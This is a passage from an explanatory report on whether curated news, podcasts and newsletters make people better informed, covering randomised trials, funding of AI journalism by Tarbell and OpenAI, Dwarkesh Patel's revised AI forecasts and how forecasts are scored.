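|---|---|---|---|
| Current affairs questions answered correctly | +0.12 | 0.07 | +0.21 |
| True stories people had heard of | +0.14 | 0.08 | +0.25 |
| Belief accuracy | +0.70 | 0.06 | +1.04 |
| Trust in the news, from 1 to 7 | +0.13 | 0.13 | |
| False stories people had heard of | not significant | 0.03 | |
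| Feeling informed | not significant | 0.01 | |

These effects are small. A gain of 0.12 is what you would get if about one person in eight answered one more question correctly and nobody else changed. But posts from two accounts are also a small part of what anyone sees on social media in two weeks.

People who sent all the screenshots and kept following the accounts gained more. But they chose to comply, so they may have been more attentive than the rest. Those who followed the accounts without turning on notifications showed no significant gain, which suggests that many people learned from the alerts rather than from browsing.

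Belief accuracy improved because people believed more true stories. They did not become better at rejecting false ones, but the survey was a weak test of this. Altay and colleagues couldn't find any new false stories circulating during the two weeks, so all the false stories in the survey were older than the trial, and the news accounts were unlikely to correct them.

People who saw more ordinary news became slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, though they did not feel better informed. Their feelings about political parties, Israel, Palestine, Russia and Ukraine did not change significantly. The improvement is evidence against the idea that ordinary news mostly misleads people. Some people avoid the news because they think it would give them a more distorted picture of the world.

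The trial is weaker evidence about broadcast news in general, because Altay and colleagues picked outlets that were popular, reliable and nonpartisan. Two hand-picked accounts are themselves a small set of curated sources. People in both groups also kept their usual sources, and television was the main source for 37% of them. The trial therefore shows the effect of adding a little more reliable news, and doesn't compare a newspaper with a specialist newsletter.

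People can also know about events but misjudge the risk they pose. A person could correctly recognise reports of five plane crashes and still greatly overestimate the danger of flying.

### More knowledge and less trust

Even partisan outlets can teach people about current events. During the 2018 US midterm campaign, Andrew Guess and three colleagues asked a third of their participants to make Fox News their browser's homepage for a month and another third to use the left-leaning HuffPost. They also asked both groups to change what they followed on social media and subscribe to newsletters. The remaining third changed nothing. YouGov recruited 1,551 people, and *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021) reports results for 1,037 of them, whose software recorded about 19 million website visits.

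The change of homepage had a modest effect on reading. The University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust* (2021) reports that participants spent less than 34 minutes a week on news sites before the trial. In the first week, the HuffPost group spent nearly 50 extra seconds a day on that site, and the Fox News group spent about two extra minutes a day on theirs. Two minutes a day is 14 minutes a week, an increase of about 40%. By the eighth week, the Fox News group was still making 3.7 extra visits a day, but the HuffPost group was making only 0.4.

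Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021) reports that people who used either site became better than the control group at telling real political events from made-up ones, though the gain didn't last. The trial had little effect on opinions, but trust in the mainstream press fell in both groups and was still lower about a year later.

Altay and colleagues found the opposite effect on trust. The outlets in their study were nonpartisan, which may explain the difference, but the study also took place in other countries and in a different year. A specialist AI podcast that often criticises newspapers could teach its listeners facts while making them trust other sources less. A quiz on AI would not detect that loss of trust.

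### Getting people to use a new source

Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models*, tried to interest 28,457 American Twitter users in reliable news. These users often posted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle. 28 automated accounts replied to some of them at most once a day for two weeks in early 2023. The replies were written by GPT-2, an early language model. Each one commented on the user's post, linked to a relevant section of a news site and suggested following that outlet.

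Users who received the replies followed slightly more news accounts. Those whose replies came from accounts with female names and pictures also liked more news posts. Most of the effects were small and limited to people who already posted about politics. Because of problems with Twitter's data, Askari and colleagues could measure changes in following for at most 11,254 users. They did not test anyone's knowledge. Recommending AI newsletters this way might also attract mostly people who already follow the subject.

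Accepting a new source can change what people read elsewhere. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to conservative or liberal outlets. The offers substantially changed the political slant of the news sites people visited.

Paying people can hold their attention for months. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recommended five social media creators to Americans aged 18 to 45 between August and December 2024. A program matched the creators to each person's interests. Some people received only the recommendations, some could also earn $1 for each creator they followed, and others could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the videos. The trial began with 4,716 people, and 75% completed the last survey in January.

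People in the quiz groups reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group. Recommendations without quizzes increased viewing only about 30% as much, even when people earned money for following the creators.

The quiz groups learned more about politics, including people whose creators avoided the subject. One possible reason is that the payments led participants to spend about 10% more time on social media overall. At election time, people assigned to progressive creators held more liberal views than those assigned to non-political ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations. By January, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to favour liberal causes over conservative ones when donating.

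This trial comes closest to testing a tailored set of sources over several months, and participants' knowledge and opinions changed together. If people given curated sources about AI scored better on a quiz, that would therefore not show that their views about extinction had become more accurate, because the person who chose the sources might have passed on their own views along with the facts.

Trust seems to have made some creators more persuasive. About 20% of the videos from one set of progressive creators were political, compared with 77% from another, yet the two sets changed policy views by similar amounts. Viewers rated the creators who seldom discussed politics as more informative and trustworthy. Podcast listeners may likewise give extra weight to a host they trust, whether or not the host is right.

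Chmel and colleagues also offered people information about two creators of longer material, such as podcasts and live shows. Only 39% asked for it, and people consumed these shows far less often than the short videos that the quizzes covered. This suggests that few people would take up a long AI podcast just because somebody recommended it. It doesn't prove that people dislike longer shows, because nobody was paid to consume them.

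### Leaving Facebook

None of these trials asked people to give up the news. The closest evidence comes from trials in which people stopped using a social media platform where they would otherwise have seen some news.

For *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, researchers assigned some participants to leave Facebook, then asked participants to judge whether 12 headlines were true. Six headlines described events from the previous week, and six were plausible inventions. Half of each set was about politics, and the rest covered subjects such as sport and entertainment. Those assigned to leave Facebook did slightly worse on political news, by 0.07 standard deviations, but no worse on the other subjects. Altay and colleagues note that earlier trials also found that people who leave Facebook know less.

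The loss is about the same size as the gain from following two news accounts, although the tests were different. Facebook also reduced well-being, so someone upset by the news may have a good reason to leave, but they probably won't be better informed about politics afterwards.

The researchers gave one group information to replace what they would have seen on Facebook. Halfway through the experiment, this group knew more about politics than people who had left Facebook without a replacement, but the evidence for a benefit was mixed overall.

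### Adding good sources or removing bad ones

Leaving a platform removes reliable and unreliable sources together. A more selective approach is to stay and reduce only the undesirable material. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a trial in which researchers cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. People then saw less from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, but none of eight attitudes changed measurably.

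Altay and colleagues argue that adding reliable news could do more good than removing misinformation. False stories are a small part of the news most people see online, and disbelief in true stories may be the bigger problem. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* also describes political misinformation as a tiny part of social media, though false and inflammatory stories circulate widely in some communities.

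Suppose a person sees 50 news stories a month, two of them false, and remembers and believes one in ten. Removing both false stories would prevent one false belief every five months. Showing the person 20 more true stories a month would add two true beliefs every month. This comparison leaves out how much each belief matters, and one false belief about a medicine could do more harm than several true beliefs about politics do good.

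The existing trials used different people and measured different things, so they can't show whether adding or removing sources works better. A better test would have one group add sources, another remove them and a third do both, then ask everyone the same questions.

The selection and order of material can also mislead people, even if every item is accurate. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment with about 1,500 people in which simple changes to how an algorithm sampled and ranked posts affected what people came to believe. A person who curates AI news makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether to put a warning or a product launch first.

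People may also remove the wrong stories from their AI news. A reader who blocked every article about extinction would have missed the accurate reports of Paul Christiano's lecture but still seen companies' unchecked claims.

### What podcasts teach

In *Sustained exposure to fact-checks can inoculate citizens against misinformation*, Bowles, Croke and colleagues compared podcasts with text over six months in South Africa. They worked with the fact-checking organisation Africa Check and recruited Facebook users between October 2020 and September 2021. Of the 8,947 people they assigned to a group, 7,331 saw their assignment and 4,541, about half, completed the final survey. Dropout rates were similar in every group.

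The control group received no fact-checks. Everyone else received three every two weeks through WhatsApp, in one of four formats. (The same team writes "twice a week" in a later version, Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2023), in *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-checks*, perhaps because "biweekly" can mean either.)

| Format | What people received |
|---|---|
| Text | A one-sentence summary of each fact-check and a link to the full article |
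| Long podcast | A lively conversation of 6 to 8 minutes explaining how the hosts checked each claim |
| Short podcast | A version lasting 4 to 6 minutes |
| Empathetic podcast | The long podcast, with added remarks about how worry for family and friends can lead people to believe false claims |

Participants also took monthly quizzes and earned a small payment for doing well. Most people who received fact-checks took quizzes about them, while the rest took quizzes about popular culture.

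Across all formats, people given fact-check quizzes became slightly better at telling true stories from false ones (by 0.06 standard deviations) and more sceptical of conspiracy theories (by 0.10). Africa Check had not covered any of the stories or theories tested, so people seem to have learned something general about judging claims. People given popular culture quizzes did not become better at telling true stories from false ones.

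The text messages and the empathetic podcast produced most of the improvement. People clicked only about 12% of the links in the text messages, so for most readers a one-sentence verdict did at least as well as several minutes of explanation. Consumption was fairly similar across the formats, so people did not simply ignore the ordinary podcasts.

This is the best evidence on whether audio itself informs people better than text, and it shows no general advantage for audio. But participants judged claims rather than explaining a complicated argument. A long conversation might be better for understanding why researchers disagree about AI, which takes more than a sentence to explain. The fact-checks also had little effect on people's wider news habits.

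Mora Ringle and Jensen-Doss (2026), in *A Critical Health Literacy Podcast to Counter Health Misinformation at Scale*, tested a podcast that teaches American parents how to judge health claims. The trial took place in May 2019 with 250 parents, all of whom are in the main analysis. One group of 128 heard the 32-minute podcast, which used stories to explain ideas such as why small studies can mislead. The other 122 heard a mindfulness meditation of about the same length, and neither group could skip ahead.

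The podcast group averaged 15.5 out of 21 on a test of critical thinking about health, compared with 13.2 for the meditation group. The gap is a little under half a standard deviation, several times larger than the gains in telling true stories from false ones in the French, German and South African trials. But the test closely matched the lesson and came only minutes after it. When the South African participants were tested on the fact-checks themselves, they gained about as much (0.41 standard deviations). Parents also had to stay on the page for the full 32 minutes, unlike listeners at home.

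One episode discussed the claim that vaccines cause autism, but the parents who heard it were no less worried about vaccine safety than the other parents. They had learned rules for judging evidence without noticeably changing their minds on a subject where those rules apply. Similarly, a listener could learn from an AI podcast how to assess a safety test and still keep the same estimate of the danger from AI.

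The American podcast was adapted from a ten-episode Ugandan one. A trial with 675 participants in Uganda also found that critical thinking improved, but a follow-up found that their skills had declined after a year.

The third audio experiment affected people's opinions. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 483 people a podcast made with Google's NotebookLM and a page of search results on the same controversial question. Some people heard the podcast first, and the rest started with the search results. The material supported one side, opposed it or was balanced. People rated their agreement on a seven-point scale at the start, between the two sources and at the end.

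People changed their attitudes more when the podcast came first. They also changed more on moderately controversial questions, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on highly controversial ones such as abortion. Wang and colleagues didn't test knowledge, and much of the material was deliberately one-sided, so a larger change doesn't mean people learned more. The order could matter for people who first hear about AI risk from a persuasive host and only later look for other views.

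The podcasts in the South African and parents' trials lasted 4 to 32 minutes, so the trials provide little evidence about longer interviews, such as Christiano's 99-minute interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Any benefit from those would also depend on whether the guests and hosts get their facts right.

### The missing trial

To test whether narrowcast sources correct people's beliefs about AI, researchers would need to assign people to AI sources for months and then score their answers to checkable questions. Existing trials show how to solve most of the practical problems. A basic trial would last six months and have four groups, each spending about an hour a week on its sources.

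| Group | Sources |
|---|---|
| General news | AI stories from two or three newspapers or broadcasters |
| Podcast | One specialist AI podcast |
| Chosen mix | General and specialist sources that an editor has selected |
| Comparison | Podcasts and newsletters on another subject, such as cooking |

A fifth group could read transcripts of the podcast. If they learned as much as the listeners, the gain would come from the podcast's content rather than its audio format. Two editors with opposite views of AI risk could each prepare a version of the chosen mix. If both versions improved people's knowledge equally but moved their estimates of extinction risk in opposite directions, the editors would have persuaded people as well as informed them.

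The researchers would have to make sure that people used the sources. When David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid people to watch CNN, participants earned the money only if they could answer questions about the programmes. They got an average of 12.4 out of 15 right, according to *Priority Theme Spotlight* from EGAP, a research network on politics and governance. Chmel and colleagues asked only about non-political details, so that the quizzes themselves would not teach politics. In an AI trial, researchers could ask how a host introduced a guest, for example.

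Paying people to use sources makes a trial less like ordinary life, so some people in every group should receive the sources without being paid to use them. Their results would show what happens when someone merely recommends a podcast.

The final test should include real and invented AI headlines to tell apart, questions about what named systems did in published tests, questions about the range of expert opinion, and forecasts of events due within a few months. People who don't know which sources are in the trial should write the questions, or the test might favour whatever the podcast covered. Participants should also estimate the risk of extinction, though researchers could only record how those estimates changed because they couldn't mark them.

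Random assignment has a drawback here, because people who choose an AI podcast may learn more from it than people who are assigned to it. To measure this, the researchers could ask all participants which group they prefer, then let half of them choose and assign the other half at random. Comparing assigned listeners who had wanted the podcast with those who had not would show whether it mainly informs people who already wanted to listen.

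A trial like this would have to be large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, the number of people each group needs at the end is roughly:

people per group = 16 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

An experiment needs about 400 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, 1,600 to detect 0.1, and about 3,300 to detect 0.07, the size of the knowledge gain in France and Germany. Adjusting for people's initial scores would reduce these numbers.

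With four groups and a target of 0.1, the researchers would need 6,400 people to finish. They would need to recruit about 8,500 if 75% stayed, as in the trial of social media creators, or about 12,600 if half dropped out, as in South Africa. Chmel and colleagues' participants won the $20 quiz payment 63% of the time, which works out to about $113 each over nine quizzes. At that rate, quiz payments for 8,500 people would total almost $1 million.

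The researchers should test everyone again six months after the payments stop. Some of the AI facts in the original quiz would be out of date by then, so they would need a second set of questions about newer events. People who had kept listening might do well on these, while those who had stopped might remember only which systems were new when the trial began.

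## How reliable podcasts and newsletters are

The podcasts in the randomised trials taught people something partly because fact-checkers or researchers prepared the content. There is no guarantee of this with ordinary podcasts and newsletters, so their audiences depend on the host or editor to choose people who know the subject, catch their mistakes and disclose who is paying.

Many listeners trust the news they hear on podcasts, but nobody appears to have published a count of factual errors in AI podcasts or newsletters. Their funding and guests are easier to examine, and in several of the best-known cases both come largely from people who already expect AI to become very powerful.

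### Long interviews and their critics

The main advantage of a podcast is time. At 150 words a minute, Paul Christiano's 99-minute interview with Dwarkesh Patel would run to about 15,000 words, many times the length of a newspaper article. A guest with that much time can explain the conditions attached to a forecast, and people who choose a specialist show will usually put up with technical detail. A show funded by subscriptions or donations also depends less on a large audience than one funded by advertising.

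Bhaskar Sunkara, the president of *The Nation*, defends long interviews in CJR's *The Idiot* (2025), a profile of the podcaster Lex Fridman. Sunkara, who has been a guest on Fridman's show, says listeners learn a lot about a guest's worldview when the guest can talk at length on their own terms. He thinks this is as valuable as a hostile interview, and trusts listeners not to believe whoever they heard last.

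Most of the profile is more critical. Fridman, a research scientist at MIT whose videos have had close to a billion views, has interviewed Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis, but he hardly ever challenges a false statement. When Donald Trump called Kamala Harris a communist and then a Marxist, Fridman did correct him, but he said that her father was the Marxist, which the *New Yorker* had found to be untrue.

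Siobhan McHugh, who studies podcasts at the University of Wollongong, calls the result "glorified PR". Guests show the sides of themselves they like, and their fame attracts more listeners, which helps Fridman get more famous guests. His rise began in 2019, when he led a study claiming that drivers using Tesla's Autopilot do not become distracted. Musk invited him to Tesla's headquarters for an interview, and Fridman's audience grew from thousands to millions.

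The move to video gives podcasts another reason to be dramatic. A Bloomberg team studied 2,002 videos that nine popular interview shows uploaded over two years. Two of its reporters, Davey Alba and Leon Yin, discussed the study with Jordan and Barker in *The New Mainstream Media*, an episode of a news literacy podcast. Alba was surprised by how little the hosts challenged their guests. The hosts also cut short clips, including some of the most outrageous moments, and tested them on social media. But Bloomberg chose shows that had large, mostly male audiences and had interviewed Trump, so the findings are weak evidence about a technical podcast on AI safety.

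The episode also shows how easily people make mistakes in conversation. Yin said that 90% of teenagers and young adults use YouTube daily, but added that he might be wrong. Alba later corrected this to 75% of American teenagers. If Yin had been the only guest, the error might have gone uncorrected.

### How far listeners trust podcast news

In *Trust in Pod*, Johnson and McCall (2025) surveyed 1,102 people in the summer of 2024 about their trust in news on podcasts. Listeners rated how strongly they agreed that they trusted the news they heard on non-news podcasts, such as comedy or true crime. Those who listened to news podcasts answered the same question about those.

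| "I trust the news I hear" | On non-news podcasts | On news podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 40% | 65% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 31% | 22% |
| Disagree | 30% | 13% |

Four in ten trusted news from shows that may employ no reporters. The figures for news podcasts are less certain because Johnson and McCall also print a second table, in which 74% of news podcast listeners trust what they hear, and they don't explain why the two tables differ.

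Johnson and McCall recruited respondents mainly through Facebook and Reddit groups for podcast fans. About 80% of the respondents were aged 25 to 44, 86% were white, and 92% of those who named their favourite genres chose true crime. Fans probably trust podcasts more than occasional listeners do. Still, Johnson and McCall cite a 2023 Pew survey in which most American podcast listeners expected the news they heard on podcasts to be accurate.

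High trust can do harm if the shows people trust most aren't the most accurate, and some of the research that Johnson and McCall review links trust to things other than accuracy. Listeners trust hosts they feel connected to, and they are more likely to consider a news podcast unbiased if they share its politics. Feeling that they know an AI podcaster after a hundred hours of listening doesn't give someone a good reason to trust that person, though they may have other good reasons.

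### Counting false claims

Bloomberg's project shows how much work it takes to check what podcasters say. The team transcribed the 603 videos with at least a million views, searched the text for political keywords and reviewed every flagged passage. Even then, Jordan and Barker's guests could report only how often the shows discussed subjects such as voting or immigration, as they had not counted false statements.

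The share of episodes that contain at least one false claim can also be a misleading measure, because it depends on how many claims each episode makes. Suppose a podcaster and a newspaper reporter each get 1% of their checkable claims wrong, and their errors are independent. An episode with 200 checkable claims would have an 87% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), while an article with 20 would have an 18% chance. The podcast would look nearly five times worse, although the two are equally accurate. A fair audit would compare errors per claim and give a wrong date less weight than a false statement about a safety test.

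Newsletters can also correct errors more easily than podcasts. Transformer, Shakeel Hashim's newsletter on AI, marks corrections in the article and repeats serious ones in a later email, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics*. Someone who has already heard a podcast episode has little reason to return to its page and see a correction posted there.

### Investing podcasts and share prices

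Researchers can use share prices as a rough test of whether podcasts spread useful information. The University of Georgia's *Investing podcasts are super popular* (2026) describes a study of 1,782 shows listed between 2008 and 2022. The researchers used AI to transcribe the shows and identify 49,772 episodes that discussed publicly traded companies.

In the three days after a podcast discussed a company's earnings, trading in its shares increased, especially among individual investors. Prices did not then reverse, as they often do after people rush to buy a fashionable share. Researchers also estimate that podcast discussions reduced the advantage that better-informed traders have over others (information asymmetry) by 22%.

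Shows that spent more time on fundamentals, meaning how a company is performing, were associated with better results for investors. So were shows with several speakers and shows that packed more information into less time. The last finding suggests that longer conversations aren't always better.

The study did not randomly assign investors to podcasts, though. Hosts choose which companies to discuss, and companies that attract careful analysis may already be easier to value. The study also measured trading and prices, not what listeners understood.

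The results may not carry over to AI, either. An investing podcaster who misjudges a company's profits can be proved wrong within months, and listeners who keep following bad advice lose money. Neither check applies to a podcaster who misjudges the risk of extinction. The closest AI parallel is a show that makes short-term predictions, such as what next year's models will do.

### Four specialist sources on AI

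Three podcasts and a newsletter show how different specialist sources can be.

| Source | What it offers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| AXRP | Interviews with AI safety researchers | The Long-Term Future Fund and individual supporters |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Long interviews and essays, many about AI | Sponsors, including an AI company |
| 80,000 Hours Podcast | Long interviews about large global problems, including AI | Mostly donors connected with effective altruism |
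| Transformer | A weekly digest, reporting and commentary | Mainly the foundation Coefficient Giving |

AXRP, the podcast on which Filan interviewed Hashim, publishes full transcripts, so readers can search an episode and check what a guest said. Filan also names the show's funders. But a podcast about research on AI risk will mostly feature people who think the risk is worth researching. Filan asked Hashim why journalists were sceptical and how his employer, Tarbell, trained reporters. He did not ask who funded Tarbell or whether its donors might influence coverage, though a reporter from outside the field probably would have.

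The 80,000 Hours Podcast belongs to a careers-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism. The organisation has an interest in persuading listeners that the problems it discusses are worth devoting their careers to, and a reason to spend less time on the view that AI risk is a distraction.

Patel sells sponsorship and endorses the products personally. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) tells the audience that Grok Bot, made by Musk's company xAI, has been a great way to hand off tasks. He was praising an AI product while hosting a debate about how soon AI could improve itself. Grok Bot also sponsored the episode *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) six days later. Patel labels the messages as sponsorship, and nothing suggests that xAI influenced the questions. He chose the guests for the September debate from researchers he knew at AI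 companies, who could describe the work at first hand but all had a stake in it.

Transformer doesn't accept advertising or sponsorship. Its editors say that AI might soon reshape society and could pose serious risks, and that they cover the subject "through that lens". They promise to disclose funding from anyone they report on. A reporter whose spouse works at an AI company may not cover that company directly, but Transformer doesn't require reporters to disclose friendships. Friendships between reporters and sources may be at least as common as such marriages in a field this small.

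Hashim told Filan that the weekly digest gives most items about a sentence each, so readers can keep up with everything. In longer pieces, he tries to draw attention to arguments he considers good. A regular reader would therefore know about far more events than most newspaper readers, but would also get one editor's view of which arguments matter.

### Tarbell's fellowships, grants and donors

Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, also pays for AI coverage in broadcast news. According to Tarbell's *Fellowship*, its main programme gives journalists and subject experts three months of training and then a nine-month placement in a newsroom. Past hosts include CBS News, *Time* and *MIT Technology Review*. Tarbell also supports experienced reporters who want to specialise and gives grants for individual projects.

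In October 2026 the Tarbell Center announced that it would give at least $10 million to newsrooms and media ventures by the end of 2027. Roush (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that the first grants were $250,000 for an investigative team at the American public broadcaster NPR and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a new video show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. The fund's priorities include AI companies' lobbying, policy, jobs, China and reports of AI incidents.

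Nearly all the listed funding for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism comes from two funders. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of it. That foundation manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The investor Jaan Tallinn gave another 8%.

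These donors could have a large effect because so few reporters specialise in AI. Tarbell had 16 fellows in 2025, and Hashim estimated early that year that only about 20 other journalists in the world covered AI full-time. If both numbers are right, the fellows made up 44% of full-time AI reporters (16 of 36). Hashim's estimate may be too low, but even if there were 100 other journalists, about one full-time AI reporter in seven would have been a Tarbell fellow.

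### Whether the money tilts coverage

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofit organisations that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations in the story, had donated to Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure to the article.

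Manifund lists a $150,000 donation from the institute, less than 1% of Tarbell's income. A donation that small is unlikely to have bought the story, but readers should have known about it from the start. OpenAI did not complain about the reporting itself.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that fellows and their newsrooms have total autonomy and that Tarbell never directs coverage. Tani thought the fellows had produced interesting work and scoops, including stories critical of OpenAI and Anthropic. He still advised editors to think carefully before accepting reporters paid by an outside organisation with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, briefly hosted a fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

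Donors can influence coverage by deciding which subjects get more reporters, even if they never interfere with individual articles. *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*, an early advertisement for the programme, said it would "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI". The risks it listed included researchers losing control of advanced systems, people using AI as a weapon, and misinformation that undermines democracy.

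In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a Tarbell employee who thinks AI might cause human extinction says Tarbell isn't an advocacy group and often funds reporting its staff disagree with. The employee gives three reasons. The staff are probably wrong about some things. If Tarbell filled newsrooms with people who all wrote about superintelligence, critics would accuse it of manipulating journalism, "and they'd be right". Editors are also much more interested in ordinary AI stories. All three reasons would lead Tarbell to fund a range of subjects, though critics might see the second as tactical.

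The fellows' published work seems to match this account. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects, while only a handful of stories were about benefits. Most of its examples concern immediate harms, such as chatbots that might encourage self-harm, deepfakes, leaks of private data and data centres' energy use. Any tilt therefore appears to be towards criticism of AI in general more than towards catastrophic risk.

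The Examiner gives no counts, though, and does not compare the fellows with anyone else. Allaham and colleagues found that most reporting on AI's dangers concerns immediate harms, so other reporters might have chosen the same subjects. A better test would compare each fellow's articles with those of other technology reporters at the same outlet in the same months.

There is even less evidence on whether the fellows are accurate. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several of them have interviewed, writes in a review on Manifund that their articles have far fewer factual errors than he is used to and that their questions are often critical. He is hardly neutral, since the review explains why he recommended giving Tarbell $10,000, but he knows first-hand whether reporters described his work correctly.

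*The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post by a different Tarbell employee, criticised outlets that dismiss talk of very powerful AI as marketing. A reader replied that doubting rapid progress was a legitimate view and that denying support to journalists who held it would be a huge mistake. The employee called this fair. Rapid progress since then has weakened the sceptics' case, but a funder that excluded them in 2025 could not have known that it would.

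### Money and access from AI companies

OpenAI has probably spent more on journalism than Tarbell has received. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, reports in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026) that OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the past few years, far more than Microsoft or Google, and has also made several large one-off gifts. He calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. He doesn't think newsrooms should refuse the money, but he urges caution about it. He discloses that two of the organisations that distribute it are occasional clients of his. Anthropic had not made similar gifts by October.

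In September, OpenAI promised another $10 million to an AI fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that half is in cash and half in credits for OpenAI's products. The credits give newsrooms a reason to become OpenAI's customers.

This money mainly helps newsrooms use AI, while Tarbell's pays people to report on it, so Tarbell's donors can influence stories about AI more directly. But OpenAI is the subject of many of those stories, and a local newspaper that depends on its grant may hesitate to investigate the company. Newsrooms should follow the rule NBC applied to Tarbell and disclose OpenAI's support whenever they write about the company.

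Funders also criticise one another. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), the Pulitzer Center accuses large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting stories about extinction. The center offers its own fellows up to $25,000 each to investigate AI's present effects. It chooses its subject as deliberately as Tarbell does, so it would be inconsistent to call only one of them biased.

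A podcaster who wants the head of an AI company to return as a guest has a reason to ask gentle questions, even if the company never pays anything. This influence is harder to disclose than funding, because listeners can look up a grant but can't tell which questions the host decided not to ask.

### Dwarkesh Patel's change of view

Patel (2026) announced a large change in his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, an essay published on 13 November. On an earlier episode of the Limitless Podcast, he had given a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. He writes that early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

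He says he changed his mind over about three months, while debating the question both on the podcast and outside it. AI's progress in mathematics had a large effect on him. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Besides proofs, mathematicians want new concepts and theories, and the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence so far that AI can supply these. AI companies mostly want to know whether a method makes a model better, so a system that tries thousands of well-defined ideas could be very useful to them even if it never invents a theory.

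Patel also cites evidence that AI already speeds up its own development:

- METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI.
- OpenAI reported that its heaviest AI users among researchers went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.
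- Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

The last two figures come from companies describing their own products. OpenAI's figure measures how much its researchers used AI, not what they achieved with it. METR's conclusion is stronger because an outside group reached it, though METR needed Anthropic's cooperation.

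Patel gave his reasons in public, then answered audience comments in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), starting with one from a reader who uses AI at work every day and saw nothing like what the essay described. His general manager, Max Farrens, put the objections to him. Farrens had helped write the essay, and an opponent might have pressed Patel harder.

Three days later he hosted a more sceptical guest, Ege Erdil. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Listeners who had just heard the host's new forecast could therefore also hear a well-informed person who expected a much longer wait.

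All this is good evidence that Patel will admit to having been wrong and that his audience can follow his reasoning. It's weaker evidence that his new forecast is right, because a commentator who was influenced by his friends' mood would also revise his views in public. If superintelligence doesn't arrive by 2030, his earlier, more cautious view will have been closer to the truth.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also changed their forecasts at the same time, after METR's report. It notes that many sceptics remain. If all three were mainly reacting to that report, their shorter forecasts are closer to one confirmation than to three, though a listener who hears all of them in one month might count each separately.

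Listeners will be able to check some podcast predictions before 2030. On Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence in 2027. Erdil predicted that by then AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

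## Forecasting records of experts, niche communities and the public

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 are useful because anyone will be able to check them. Experts, forum members and the public have recorded many other AI forecasts since 2021, and enough of them can now be checked to compare the groups. In the largest comparison, experts were far more accurate than the public, but nearly everyone, including the experts, expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

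### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will release a new AI model by June, another gives 30%, and the company does release one, their scores are 0.04 and 0.49.

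| | The company releases it | The company doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who said 80% | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 | (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 |
| Forecaster who said 30% | (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 | (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 |

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A single score means little because events with a 30% chance happen quite often, so researchers average scores over many questions.

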